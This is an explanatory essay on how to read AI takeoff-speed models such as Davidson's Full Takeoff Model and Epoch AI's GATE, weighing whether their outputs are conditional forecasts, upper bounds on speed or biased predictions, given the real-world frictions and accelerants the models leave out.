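# How to Read AI Takeoff Models That Leave Out Real-World Frictions: Upper Bounds, Conditional Forecasts or Biased Predictions

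## What takeoff models calculate, and three ways to read the result

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from being substantially useful to the economy to matching or surpassing humans at nearly all cognitive work. Economists and AI researchers build quantitative models to calculate how many years this would take, given assumptions about computing power, research spending and the difficulty of the remaining work. Tom Davidson built an early example, the Full Takeoff Model, for a 2023 report commissioned by the funder Open Philanthropy, and his median result was about three years.

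Davidson thought the length of takeoff worth estimating because a short one would leave people little time to notice warning signs or to do safety research on systems that resemble the dangerous ones. But the modellers leave out much of what slows a technology down in practice, such as approval delays, retraining and the rebuilding of firms, as well as some things that would speed it up. So people disagree about what the estimates mean. Some read them as describing an idealised world, some as a limit on how fast takeoff could be, and some as predictions that are too fast.

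### Where the clock starts and stops

A takeoff duration is the calendar time between a stated start milestone and a stated end milestone. Without both, the number means nothing.

Davidson measures takeoff as the time between when AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and when it could readily automate 100 percent. He weights each task by the total wages people earned doing it in 2020. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, the long version of his study, "readily" means that an organisation would find the necessary engineering and workflow changes profitable and could finish them within a year if it made them a priority. Automating a task, rather than just performing it, also requires enough computing power to run AI copies in place of everyone who does the task now.

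Davidson calls the 20 percent start "fairly arbitrary". With a 5 percent threshold, a one-off success such as self-driving cars might count as the start of takeoff, and with a 50 percent threshold, AI might already be transforming the economy by then. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom instead measured takeoff from human-level AI to AI far beyond it. Davidson guesses that this later period would last less than a year. The same course of events could therefore be a three-year takeoff by Davidson's milestones and a takeoff of under a year by Bostrom's.

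Other definitions are based on economic growth. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* contrasts Bostrom's use of clock time with the view of the economist Robin Hanson, who identifies takeoff by a jump to much faster economic growth. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test that needs no start date. Under this test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year.

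Even when the start and end percentages are fixed, the length of a takeoff depends on which tasks are counted. In Davidson's simulations, the median time from 20 to 100 percent is 2.9 years for tasks in the general economy and 4.3 years for tasks in software and hardware research. Both figures come from the same simulated futures, but the research period starts earlier because Davidson gives weight to the possibility that AI automates research well before other work.

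### Capability and impact

Capability takeoff is how fast AI's abilities grow, and impact takeoff is how fast its actual effects on the world grow. Davidson's 20-to-100 measure is about capability takeoff, because it concerns what AI could readily do rather than what people have set it to do. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, stating that "Automatability does not imply automation". Firms may keep employing people because the technology spreads slowly or the law requires human workers.

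Capability takeoff can be faster or slower than impact takeoff. If AI becomes very capable within a few years but regulators and cautious firms let it into the economy over several decades, capability takeoff is fast and impact takeoff is slow. If the delays shrink as systems improve, the effects of many years of progress may arrive close together, making impact takeoff faster than capability takeoff.

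A lack of physical equipment can also limit AI's effects even as its abilities advance. Davidson guesses, wildly by his own account, that unlimited AI able to do every cognitive task would raise world output only about sixfold if nobody added machines or buildings.

Davidson trusts his capability figures more than his impact figures, because the impact figures need extra assumptions about equipment, regulation and the labour of fitting AI into existing work. But capability is harder to observe. Anyone can check national statistics to see whether output growth has gone from 5 to 20 percent a year, another of his proposed measures, but nobody publishes the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate. Davidson concedes that such quantities may be products of the growth model with no firm counterpart in reality.

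### The shared machinery

Most of these models use effective compute, which is the quantity of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a new algorithm trains the same system with half the computation, effective compute doubles. A modeller assumes that AI at the end milestone needs some multiple of the effective compute needed at the start milestone, then calculates how long the world takes to achieve that increase.

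Davidson gives a simple version of the calculation, in which the gap is a factor of one million. Spending on training grows at 30 percent a year, computation per dollar at 40 percent and algorithmic efficiency at 40 percent. Because these rates are continuously compounded, they add up to 110 percent, and at that pace a millionfold increase takes about 13 years.

That version has no feedback. The full models add the feedback loops described in *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of slides on the same framework. Better AI automates more tasks. Automating research tasks speeds up the search for better algorithms and chips, and automating other tasks raises output, which pays for more investment in AI. Each of these increases effective compute, which lets AI do a larger share of tasks, and the cycle repeats. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) has the same loop,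 with the economic side in more detail.

How hard the loop pulls depends largely on how fast research runs out of easy discoveries. For this the modellers borrow the semi-endogenous growth model, in which research effort drives progress but each further improvement is harder to find. The economist Charles Jones introduced it in 1995. In symbols, the rate of improvement in technology A is

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

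where L is research labour and δ its productivity. An exponent λ below 1 means that researchers partly duplicate one another's work, and a positive β means that ideas get harder to find as the field advances.

Davidson estimates from historical data, some of which he calls shaky, that each doubling of cumulative spending on software research yields about 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a field has spent 100 units so far. The next 1.25 doublings cost another 100 units, the following 1.25 cost 200, and the 1.25 after that cost 400, so progress slows if the budget stays flat.

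If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the number of AI researchers rises in step with algorithmic efficiency. Over one round the workforce grows about 2.4 times, while the next round requires only twice as much research, so each round takes about 16 percent less time than the one before. If the return were 0.8 doublings instead of 1.25, the workforce would grow only 1.7 times per round, each round would take 15 percent longer than the last, and progress would fade. Rounds get shorter only if the return is above 1. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, call this return r and treat its value after full automation as the main point in the literature on diminishing returns.

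Above 1, the rounds shrink so regularly that technology in the model becomes infinite on a finite date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. He thinks such a curve may fit for a while but must fail before that date.

The other part of these models covers the period before AI can do everything. A bottleneck is a slow or unautomated task or input that limits overall output however fast the rest improves. The substitution parameter, rho, sets how far high output on some tasks can make up for low output on others. At rho = 1, extra output on one task makes up for a shortage on another unit for unit. When rho is below zero, the tasks are complements, like the steps in building a house, where no number of finished drawings can make up for missing bricklayers.

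If AI automates half of all tasks in an economy, the people who did them move to the other half and double the effort there. AI at least keeps pace on its own half, so output at least doubles. If AI then becomes unlimited, output rises further, up to a ceiling that depends on rho. In Davidson's formula, automating a share x of tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1−x) and at most 1/(1−x) raised to the power 1 + 1/(−rho). His best guess for rho is −0.5, which makes the power 3, so output in this example can rise at most eightfold. The table applies his formula to other values.

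| rho | Ceiling with 20 percent of tasks automated | With 50 percent | With 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2 times | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| −1 | 1.6 times | 4 times | 100 times |
| −2 | 1.4 times | 2.8 times | 32 times |

The choice of rho has little effect early on but a very large one near the end. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) estimates that rho would have to be roughly −2 or lower to block massive increases in output, and suggests this may be lower than economists find plausible. Some authors use the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−rho), instead. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses σ = 0.61 for AI research, or a rho of about −0.64.

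Tadepalli also separates two kinds of progress that effective compute combines: growth in the share of research tasks AI can do, and growth in how much it produces per unit of computation on those tasks. In his model, a lasting acceleration is possible only if both continue. If the share stops growing, the tasks only humans can do become the bottleneck, and if efficiency stops growing, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks, leaving too little computation for each.

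### What the modellers leave out

A friction is a real-world factor that slows the development, adoption or effect of AI. An accelerant is a factor omitted from a model that speeds up AI progress or its effects. Both occur at every stage between the laboratory and the wider economy, and a model may cover one stage in detail and skip the next.

Models of the AI-building stage commonly leave out data. Davidson models computation and algorithms as inputs but not data or training environments, and Epoch AI lists data availability and quality as missing from its own model. Calendar time is another gap. Chan and colleagues note that a training run can take three months or more, however many researchers are waiting for it. Tadepalli models only the computation used to run automated researchers, not the computation used for training and experiments, so his conditions cannot show whether either would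 stall the loop.

Some factors speed up progress at this stage too. In the theory of *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), automating a task generates data that makes further automation possible, and this effect can spread to other tasks that draw on similar skills. Ord points out that many models let AI become cheaper to run but never more intelligent, so he considers them "something of a lower bound" on how explosive progress could be.

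Running AI takes chips, and Davidson's measure takes into account whether there is enough computation to replace the workers. But he assumes that AI will do a task more cheaply than a person as soon as it can do the task. He admits that a surge in demand might push chip prices back up, and that he has not analysed by how much. Holding the stock of chips fixed, as Tadepalli does, can bias a model in the other direction, because it leaves out the loop in which AI earns money that buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues think this loop is already visible in the revenues of individual firms.

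The omissions are clearest in adoption. Davidson says his framework ignores the lag between developing and deploying AI, and regulation, safety concerns and political resistance can also slow adoption. But more capable systems may need less time to win acceptance, so AI's impact could grow faster than its capabilities.

In the last stage, reorganisation, firms redesign work around a technology, and workers move or retrain. Davidson defines his milestone with the word "readily", which allows for up to a year of such changes, so his durations don't measure how long organisations would actually take. Epoch AI's model includes a cost for expanding capital quickly, but it covers only two extremes for workers displaced by AI, who either move smoothly to the remaining tasks or leave the labour force for good. It also leaves out productivity growth from research outside AI, which would raise output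 if AI sped up medicine or engineering.

Delays in adoption or reorganisation affect impact takeoff first, and a capability forecast may still be right. But in models with the economic loop, slow adoption also reduces revenue and investment, which leaves AI less capable some years later than it would otherwise have been.

### Three readings of one number

A stands for the full list of assumptions behind a model run, and Y stands for an outcome, such as takeoff taking less than three years.

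A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome Y if an assumption A holds, without implying that A will hold. A prediction gives the overall probability of Y. To turn a conditional forecast into a prediction, a forecaster also needs the probability of A and the probability of Y if A fails. An upper bound on speed means that Y cannot come sooner than the stated time, whether or not the assumptions hold.

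A conditional forecast can differ widely from a prediction, as an example with invented numbers shows. Let A be the assumption that data, chips, regulation and adoption cause no serious delay, and let Y be a takeoff in under three years. Suppose a modeller correctly works out that Y has an 80 percent chance if A holds. If A has a 25 percent chance of holding, and Y has a 10 percent chance when A fails, the probability of Y is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1, or 27.5 percent. Anyone who repeats "80 percent" as a prediction is therefore wrong by more than fifty percentage points, though the modeller made no mistake. The charge of bias applies only if the modeller, or someone quoting the result, has presented it as a prediction.

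Knowing that a model leaves things out is not enough to determine whether its forecast is too fast or too slow. If A were most likely to fail because the modeller had missed something that speeds up takeoff, the chance of Y without A might be 90 percent. The probability of Y would then be 87.5 percent, which is higher than the conditional figure.

A conditional forecast can also be sound without being an upper bound. In the first set of numbers, a fast takeoff still had a 10 percent chance if the assumptions failed. If the forecast were a true upper bound, that chance would be zero.

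The word "bound" is also confusing because a faster takeoff is a shorter one, so an upper bound on speed is a lower bound on duration. If effective compute has to grow ten-thousandfold and cannot grow more than tenfold a year, takeoff lasts at least four years. Ord's "lower bound" was on the pace of progress, which makes it an upper bound on duration. People who call takeoff models a bound usually mean the opposite, an upper bound on speed.

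Finally, a median cannot be a bound, because half of the modeller's own simulations finish sooner. Someone who holds the upper-bound reading therefore has to apply it to each run, claiming that the real world would take at least as long as the simulation with the same inputs.

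## The case for reading the outputs as conditional forecasts

Tom Davidson published the inputs and intermediate results of his Full Takeoff Model, along with a list of what he had left out. This makes the model a good test of the conditional reading. On that reading, the output is how long takeoff would last if AI improves as his equations describe and people use it for each task as soon as it can do that task profitably.

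### From a gap and a speed to a duration

In his summary for Open Philanthropy, Davidson first estimates how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can readily perform all cognitive tasks than AI that can readily perform 20 percent of them. His best guess is four orders of magnitude, or 10,000 times as much, though he finds anything from one to eight orders plausible. In his central scenario, a training run of 10^32 operations with 2020 algorithms produces AI that can do 20 percent of tasks, and a run of 10^36 produces AI that can do them all.

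The evidence on the size of this gap is thin, and the estimates differ. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation to train as its predecessor, GPT-2. Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about five orders of magnitude. Among humans, larger brains go with slightly higher IQ scores, and extrapolating far beyond the data gives a gap of about two orders of magnitude. If AI can learn the easier tasks from examples lasting seconds but needs examples lasting months for the hardest, the gap could exceed five.

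The effective compute in the largest training run grows through better software, better hardware and more spending. Davidson assumes that investors "wake up" to AI's value when AI could readily automate 6 percent of tasks, and that investment speeds up from then on.

For software, he guesses that cumulative research spending will grow by about 25 percent a year. He estimates that each doubling of that spending brings 1.25 doublings of efficiency, so software improves by about 31 percent a year and doubles every 2.2 years. For hardware, past data suggest that each doubling of cumulative research spending brings about five doublings of computation per dollar. But if growth in annual spending jumps from 5 to 17 percent, cumulative spending takes about eight years to reach even 10 percent annual growth, so at first computation per dollar doubles only about every three years. Spending on the largest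 run depends on world spending on chips, which he expects to double every three years, and on the share of chips used in that run, which developers can raise quickly until it reaches a cap.

Together these sources add about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first, and about 0.4 once the share stops rising. If the rising share covers one of the four orders, the other three take about eight years. Davidson compares this toy calculation to a world in which nobody deploys the AI and developers only use it for demonstrations.

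The full model treats human investment in more detail. Factories have to produce new chip designs before they add to the stock of computing power, researchers duplicate some of one another's work, and returns fall as hardware and software approach their limits. These complications lengthen the best guess from 8 years to about 12. The Full Takeoff Model therefore includes several frictions that delay making AI, but Davidson left out most of those that delay using it.

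When he then lets AI do some of the work in software research, hardware research and the wider economy, the same scenario takes about 5 years. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives 14 years instead of 12 for the run without automation, so the 12-year figure is only approximate.

Davidson uses simple mathematics to explain why automation saves so much time. Suppose x is the share of all tasks that AI has yet to take over, and it must fall from 0.8 to zero. If x falls at a constant speed of one unit a year, this takes 0.8 years. If it falls at a speed of 1/x, because people and AI concentrate on fewer and fewer remaining tasks, it takes 0.8²/2, or 0.32 years, which is 2.5 times faster.

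By the same formula, x falls from 0.8 to 0.4 in 0.24 of those 0.32 years, so three-quarters of this simplified takeoff passes while AI's share of tasks rises from 20 to 60 percent. A friction that slows research by a fixed percentage adds the most time in that early stretch.

### Ten thousand simulations

Each of these figures comes from a single set of inputs. To allow for his uncertainty, Davidson ran the model 10,000 times, drawing each input at random between a conservative and an aggressive value. He redrew the inputs whenever they implied that AI could already automate more than 1 percent of the economy or more than 5 percent of AI research, which he thought clearly false at the time.

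This rule removed many runs with wide gaps, because a wide gap combined with a low training requirement puts the start of takeoff in the past. The median gap fell from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3, and the median takeoff fell to about 4 years. Allowing that AI research may be easier to automate than other work shortened the median takeoff further, to about 3 years.

The table shows the number of years it takes to go from 20 to 100 percent. For the last column, Davidson assumed that AI is easier to train, with a median requirement of about 10^31 operations instead of 10^36.

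| Percentile | General economy | Software and hardware research | General economy, AI easier to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 50 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| 80 | 7.6 | 9.6 | 3.9 |
| 90 | 12.5 | 14.6 | 6.1 |
| 99 | 28 | 30.7 | 20 |

These durations cover only the runs in which AI could automate all cognitive tasks by 2100. Under Davidson's main assumptions, at least a tenth of the runs did not reach that point. Those are mostly runs in which AI is very hard to develop, and in this model harder development tends to go with a longer takeoff. Including them would raise the upper percentiles.

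The 5-year result depends on one particular set of inputs, whereas the 3-year median comes from simulations that average over Davidson's uncertainty about the inputs. The median still depends on the equations, and therefore on whatever they leave out. It is closer to a prediction than the 5-year figure, but it is still conditional.

### What "readily" assumes

Davidson's use of "readily" accounts for some of the missing friction, because it allows at most a year of profitable engineering and workflow changes. Suppose an AI system could process insurance claims, but only after the insurer had spent three years rebuilding its records. Davidson would not count claims processing as a task this system can readily perform, but would count it for a later system that could work with the existing records.

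Davidson's takeoff starts when AI can fit into 20 percent of all work without much redesign, and this requirement delays the start. He cites the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who found in 2018 that machine learning could do some tasks in most occupations but fully automate few occupations, and that firms usually have to redesign jobs to benefit. If partial automation is this awkward, AI that meets the 20 percent requirement must already be very capable, and may be only a little less capable than AI that can do everything. Davidson therefore settled on a smaller gap between the two than he otherwise would have. Friction of this kind shortens his takeoff because it delays the 20 percent milestone more than the 100 percent milestone.

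The definition covers only the delay that a determined organisation could not avoid. It leaves out delays caused by firms that postpone adopting AI, regulators who forbid it and customers who distrust it. Davidson calculates that AI at the 20 percent milestone could add about $10 trillion a year to world output if firms used it wherever it was profitable, but firms might be using very little of it. A forecast of capability can be consistent with such low use, since both milestones are about what AI could do.

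However, the word "readily" only defines what the milestones mean. In the simulation, AI starts work on research and production as soon as it is able to, which cuts takeoff from about 12 years to 5. If laboratories took two years to trust AI with chip design, the milestones would mean the same thing, but the simulation would reach the second one too early.

In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of Davidson's draft doubted that a smaller gap could always stand in for deployment delays. Both shorten the measured takeoff, but the path between the milestones could look completely different. The reviewer suggested either justifying the substitution or modelling the delays explicitly.

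### The limitations Davidson states

Davidson gives a direction for most of his simplifications. The last two rows come from the *Takeoff speeds report*.

| Simplification in the model | Effect on takeoff of correcting it | Davidson's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| People deploy AI without delay | Slower in one respect, faster in another | Early systems would help later than the model assumes, but he expects short delays in AI research and chip production, and weaker systems may wait longer than stronger ones |
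| AI improves continuously as inputs grow | Faster | A sudden jump could cross even a wide gap |
| Workers move at once to tasks AI cannot do | Slower | Fewer people would be improving AI, mainly if AI takes over whole jobs |
| Data and training environments are not inputs | Either | The effect depends on how quickly developers can expand them |
| Investment follows a fixed pattern before and after the wake-up | None given | He calls these assumptions "hacky" because they ignore investors' incentives |
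| AI does not speed up research outside software and hardware | Faster, though perhaps not by much | New technology takes years to raise output |
| AI helps chip factories no more than it helps other industries | Faster | High demand for chips would probably draw more AI into making them |

Davidson puts about 6 percent on a jump worth more than ten years of earlier progress somewhere around human-level ability.

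Because the corrections point in different directions, the list alone doesn't show that Davidson's durations are too short. He is more definite about economic growth. In his simulations, the median doubling time of world output is 2.4 years when AI is two years from being able to automate everything, and 0.7 years when it is one year away. Davidson agrees with the critics here, saying that the lack of deployment delays strongly suggests these growth rates are too high.

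### Why leaving frictions out can be sound

A simplified model can isolate a mechanism. We can't observe the same technological transition both with and without machines that do research, but Davidson can run his model both ways. The difference between the two results, 12 years and 5, is his estimate of what automation contributes. If the model also included guesses about regulators and cautious managers, the two runs would differ for more reasons, and it would be harder to tell which mattered.

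By changing one input at a time, Davidson also found that a wider gap makes takeoff longer but brings full automation sooner, if the difficulty of full automation stays the same. This is because weaker AI arrives earlier and starts helping with the research. The result holds in the model as long as the other inputs do not change, but in practice whatever widened the gap might affect them too. For example, a shortage of data for the hardest tasks might discourage investors and delay full automation.

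Explicit assumptions also help critics find the source of a disagreement. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* describes the mathematics of a model "meant to illustrate" the future course of AI and the economy, and an online version lets readers change the inputs. In one scenario, the best guess for the length of takeoff is 5 years, while aggressive inputs give 0.4 years and conservative inputs give 27. Two people who disagree about takeoff can enter their own values and see which ones account for the difference.

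Readers can also add their own delays. In the toy calculation, effective compute grows by an average of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year. Someone who expects data shortages to cut this to 0.4 would get 10 years instead of 8. Someone who thinks companies will keep AI out of research and production altogether can use the run without automation, which takes about 12 years.

That run is an extreme case of slow deployment. With Davidson's best-guess inputs, it suggests that deployment delays alone would leave takeoff lasting between 5 and 12 years (or 14, according to his longer report). This range depends on investors increasing their spending after seeing demonstrations, without waiting for revenue. If they waited, takeoff could last longer.

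The reviewer compared Davidson's project to forecasting the Industrial Revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity or aircraft. The reviewer expected reality to differ substantially from the model but still valued it as a baseline that people could criticise and compare with events. They also asked Davidson to present his conclusions as the model's results under certain parameter estimates, in effect as conditional forecasts.

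### When the assumptions are too unlikely

Organisations will never deploy AI with no delay at all, so a forecast that holds only if there is no delay would be useless. To defend the model, one has to show that a short delay changes the result only a little. This is true of some of the outputs but not others.

If AI does all software research and the return is Davidson's 1.25, each round of improvement takes 16 percent less time than the one before. If the first round takes six months, ten rounds take 31 months and multiply efficiency almost 6,000 times. Mathematically, infinitely many rounds would finish within 38 months. If testing and release add a month to every round, ten rounds take 41 months, about a third longer, but the total time for infinitely many rounds is no longer finite.

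The estimate for ten rounds is therefore still useful if the assumption is slightly wrong, but the prediction of infinite progress is not. The reviewer made this point about any growth curve that heads towards infinity, which requires the delay between inventing and deploying technology to shrink towards zero. The reviewer thought Davidson should state and defend that assumption if he was relying on it.

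Doubts about the equations are harder to deal with, because changing an input may not capture them. Davidson assumes that some amount of computation would have been enough for full automation with 2020 algorithms, and that better algorithms only reduce this amount. The reviewer thought new techniques might not fit this assumption, as seemed true of chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model write out intermediate steps before answering. So the reviewer saw a good chance of a much faster takeoff than Davidson predicted. But if the model's approach was right, the reviewer thought takeoff could be slower than Davidson predicted, because his gap looked too small.

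*Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds 2023* raises a doubt in the other direction, that weaknesses of deep learning might stop current methods from reaching full automation. The weaknesses it lists include confusing correlation with causation, failing to generalise beyond the training data, and poor performance in mathematics, where AI has since become much stronger.

Both doubts affect how much a reader should learn from Davidson's result, though neither shows that he worked out the consequences of his assumptions incorrectly. Suppose the model leads someone to raise their estimate of the chance of a takeoff in under three years, if its assumptions hold, from 20 percent to 80 percent. Their overall forecast rises by 42 percentage points if they think the assumptions have a 70 percent chance of holding, but by only 6 if they think that chance is 10 percent.

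A conditional forecast can also be hard to refute. If takeoff lasted 20 years, Davidson could say that his assumptions had not held. The reviewer rated the lack of validation a medium-severity weakness. One suggested test was to start the model in 2012 and see how well it predicted the following decade, although Davidson had probably fitted some inputs to that period. Another was to identify the model's earliest surprising predictions. Davidson notes in the *Takeoff speeds report* that a view about takeoff can produce predictions about the precursors of human-level AI, and that forecasters can change their minds if those predictions turn out wrong. They could start by comparing his assumed growth in training runs, software efficiency and research spending with actual growth.

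### Davidson's own probabilities

Davidson also published his personal probabilities for takeoff, and his medians are close to the model's. His median is 3 years for the general economy, compared with 2.9 in the simulations, and 5 years for software and hardware research, compared with 4.3. A reader could reasonably conclude that he treats the output as a prediction.

Some of his wording supports reading the outputs as conditional forecasts. His abstract calls 3 years "the model's median prediction". In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he assumes no sudden jumps in progress and gives a probability of about 15 percent to a takeoff of under a year and about 60 percent to one of under five years. Those odds are fairly close to the simulated ones.

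He reached his personal figures by adjusting the simulated ones by eye, for delays that lengthen takeoff and jumps that shorten it. The adjustments roughly cancel at the median but widen the range around it. His 90th percentile for the general economy is 20 years, compared with 12.5 in the simulations, and his 10th percentile is 0.3 years, compared with 0.8. He therefore doesn't treat the simulated distribution as his forecast. Someone who considers sudden jumps very unlikely would leave out that adjustment and probably arrive at a longer median than his.

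Even his personal probabilities assume no unusually large effort to slow down, such as delaying deployment by more than six months because of catastrophic risks, though they do allow for ordinary testing and gradual release. Anyone who expects governments or companies to make such an effort would have to lengthen his estimates.

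## The case for reading the outputs as an upper bound on speed

In his summary for Open Philanthropy, Davidson generally lengthened his simulated takeoffs by about 30 percent when he turned them into personal probabilities, to allow for slow deployment, workers changing tasks and the labour of gathering data. He also added about 10 percentage points to the chance of a takeoff in under a year, mostly because AI might improve in a sudden jump. Someone who accepts the delays but rules out the jump has only reasons to expect a slower takeoff than the model gives, and can therefore read the model's speed as an upper bound.

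### The argument and who has made it

A driver who covers 300 kilometres at no more than 100 kilometres an hour needs at least three hours. Traffic and fuel stops can only make the trip longer, so the three-hour figure is useful even to someone who knows nothing about the traffic. On the upper-bound reading, a takeoff model works the same way. The modeller divides a gap in effective compute by a speed to get a time, and regulation, retraining and cautious managers can only make the takeoff longer than that.

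The models give AI advantages it will not have in practice. In Davidson's model, AI starts work on a task as soon as it is able to. In GATE, Epoch AI's model, a single planner who knows the future decides how the whole world invests, and by default displaced workers switch tasks at once. Real economies are less well organised. Real-world delays are also familiar from earlier technologies, while most of the things that might speed up takeoff are speculative.

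Even so, this reading is hard to find in print, though it is easy to attribute to people. Epoch AI calls GATE's outputs conditional forecasts. In *On not feeling the AGI*, a commentator complains that GATE ignores regulatory, legal and social frictions and therefore can't show what to expect, but doesn't claim that the model sets an upper limit on speed.

The clearest written version of the upper-bound argument is about economic growth and doesn't mention takeoff duration. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a RAND study, compares an economy in which AI agents can replace workers and researchers with one in which AI only assists them. The economy with agents grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average and is about 3.6 times larger by 2045. Sytsma says the results establish "an upper bound on potential economic upsides" because he assumes that the AI is safe and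 that deploying it brings no major transition costs.

But Sytsma also assumes that research will work as it has in the past, and he concedes that advanced AI could change this and raise growth above his estimates. The 3.8 points are only an average, and in some of his simulations the economy with agents ends up several orders of magnitude larger than the one without them, so the average isn't an upper bound even on his own results.

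For a model's speed to be a true ceiling on takeoff, four conditions have to hold:

- Everything the modeller left out slows takeoff down.
- The inputs do not already contain the frictions that the reader has in mind.
- Adding frictions never brings the start and end milestones closer together.
- The modeller set the inputs at the fast end of what is plausible.

### Accelerants the models leave out

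Davidson and Epoch AI both assume that better algorithms multiply computation by the same factor at any system size. The reviewer of Davidson's draft gave a counterexample in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*. Transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, gain more from extra computation than older LSTM networks do, so their advantage grows with the size of the training run.

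The reviewer calculated that a fixed multiplier would understate this advantage about 150-fold between runs of 10^24 and 10^36 operations. With three such breakthroughs, the estimate would be wrong by a factor of several million. These figures are very uncertain because they come from extrapolating one comparison across twelve orders of magnitude, but an error of this kind would make the takeoff in Davidson's model too slow.

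The reviewer also expected AI to take on cognitive work that humans cannot do, which would add to output, and perhaps to research, before AI had automated all human work. Davidson weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020, so work that no human does has a weight of zero. GATE also uses a fixed list of tasks.

Greenblatt makes a broader version of this complaint in *Comments from Ryan*, a review of GATE. He thinks Epoch AI's assumptions amount to ignoring superhuman performance, whether in speed or quality. He spent about three hours on the review, skimmed parts of the paper, and was unsure whether other settings would have brought the model closer to his views.

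Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, write that criticism of GATE "comes from both directions". Sceptics say the model leaves out the slow spread of technology, the robots needed for manual work and the effects of market power. Some AI researchers say it is far too conservative because it leaves out a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI keeps improving its own software without needing many more chips. In GATE, software could improve that fast only if the whole economy grew by something like 1,000 percent a year.

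The table shows which accelerants each model covers.

| Accelerant | In the Full Takeoff Model? | In GATE? |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden jumps in capability | No | No |
| Algorithmic advances that don't act as a multiplier on computation | No | No |
| Cognitive tasks that no human can do | No | No |
| Faster progress in research outside AI | No | No |
| Software progress that speeds up without much economic growth | Yes | No |
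| Giving AI more time to think instead of training a larger system | Off by default in the draft | Yes |

Some of these accelerants may never matter, and Davidson considers a large jump unlikely. A reader who finds them all unlikely can still say that takeoff will probably be no faster than in the model, but that is a prediction and needs a probability. A strict bound requires more than frictions outweighing accelerants on average, because it fails if accelerants could outweigh frictions even occasionally.

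### Frictions already in the data

Modellers often estimate their inputs from past data, and delays slowed past progress too. Epoch AI estimates the returns to chip research from data on graphics processors between 2006 and 2022. It then scales the equation so that chip efficiency initially grows at the observed rate, which it puts at 27.5 percent a year. That rate already reflects whatever slows chip research today, such as failed designs or a shortage of engineers.

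Suppose these delays reduce the growth rate of efficiency by a fifth. Without them, efficiency would grow by about 34 percent a year instead of the model's starting rate of 27.5 percent. A reader who assumes the 27.5 percent excludes these delays and reduces it by a fifth gets 22 percent, which counts the delays twice. If AI removed the delays, for instance by catching failed designs earlier, real growth could exceed the model's starting rate.

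The same is true of building factories. Epoch AI sets how quickly the stock of chips can grow using a sample of 635 chip factories, which took between 1.6 and 2.2 years to go from the start of construction to production. Davidson's guess that world spending on AI chips will double every three years also draws on factory construction times, and on how fast countries expanded munitions production in wartime. Greenblatt asks whether AI could speed up factory construction. If it could, both models would be too slow on this point.

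Nobody has data on how long firms take to adopt AI that can do most cognitive work. Davidson's model contains no adoption lag, so a reader can add one without double counting.

### When a friction shortens takeoff

Suppose that in a model, weak AI, which is useful enough to raise output substantially, arrives in year 0, and strong AI, which can do nearly all cognitive work, arrives in year 3. If weak AI takes four years to spread through the economy and strong AI takes two, their effects come in years 4 and 5. The gap between the effects is then one year instead of three.

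The lags delay both effects, but they delay the effect of weak AI more, so the time between the two effects is shorter than the model's takeoff duration. It equals the model's duration, plus the lag for strong AI, minus the lag for weak AI.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a disagreement about whether adoption lags will shrink as AI improves. On one view, advanced systems could get past the usual barriers by adapting to each organisation, learning on the job and solving their own deployment problems. On the other, regulatory approval, liability and infrastructure will delay adoption however capable the AI is.

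The second view supports the upper bound less than it seems to. If weak AI arrived in year 0 and strong AI in year 3, and both took four years to spread, their effects would come in years 4 and 7, still three years apart. Frictions lengthen the gap only if strong AI faces longer delays than weak AI. That could happen if regulators were more cautious about stronger systems, or if the last tasks to be automated needed new machinery.

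The example leaves out the feedback from deployment to development. If weak AI spreads slowly, it earns less money and does less research, so strong AI takes longer to develop. Slow deployment would have to delay strong AI by two years to bring the gap back to three years. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, keeping AI out of research and production altogether adds about seven years, so a two-year delay is possible. But he expects AI research and chip production to adopt AI quickly, because they face fewer regulations and have no distrustful customers. If he is right, weak AI could speed up research while the rest of the economy has barely begun to use it, and the effects of weak and strong AI would arrive close together.

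The gap can even be negative when it starts with an effect and ends with a capability. In the example, weak AI has its effect in year 4, but strong AI exists from year 3. Davidson's model predicts the time between AI actually adding $10 trillion a year to world output and AI being able to kill everyone if it wanted to. He expects the real gap to be many years shorter than the model predicts, and "plausibly negative". In that case, AI could become dangerous before it had made much difference to the economy.

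Davidson thinks the direction of his model's error depends on which milestones mark the start and end of takeoff. If both are capabilities, he expects real takeoff to be slower than in the model, because early systems will start helping with research later than he assumes. If both are effects, such as world output growing at 5 percent and then at 20 percent, he thinks shrinking lags might more than offset that delay and make real takeoff faster than in the model. The case for an upper bound is therefore strongest when takeoff is measured by capabilities.

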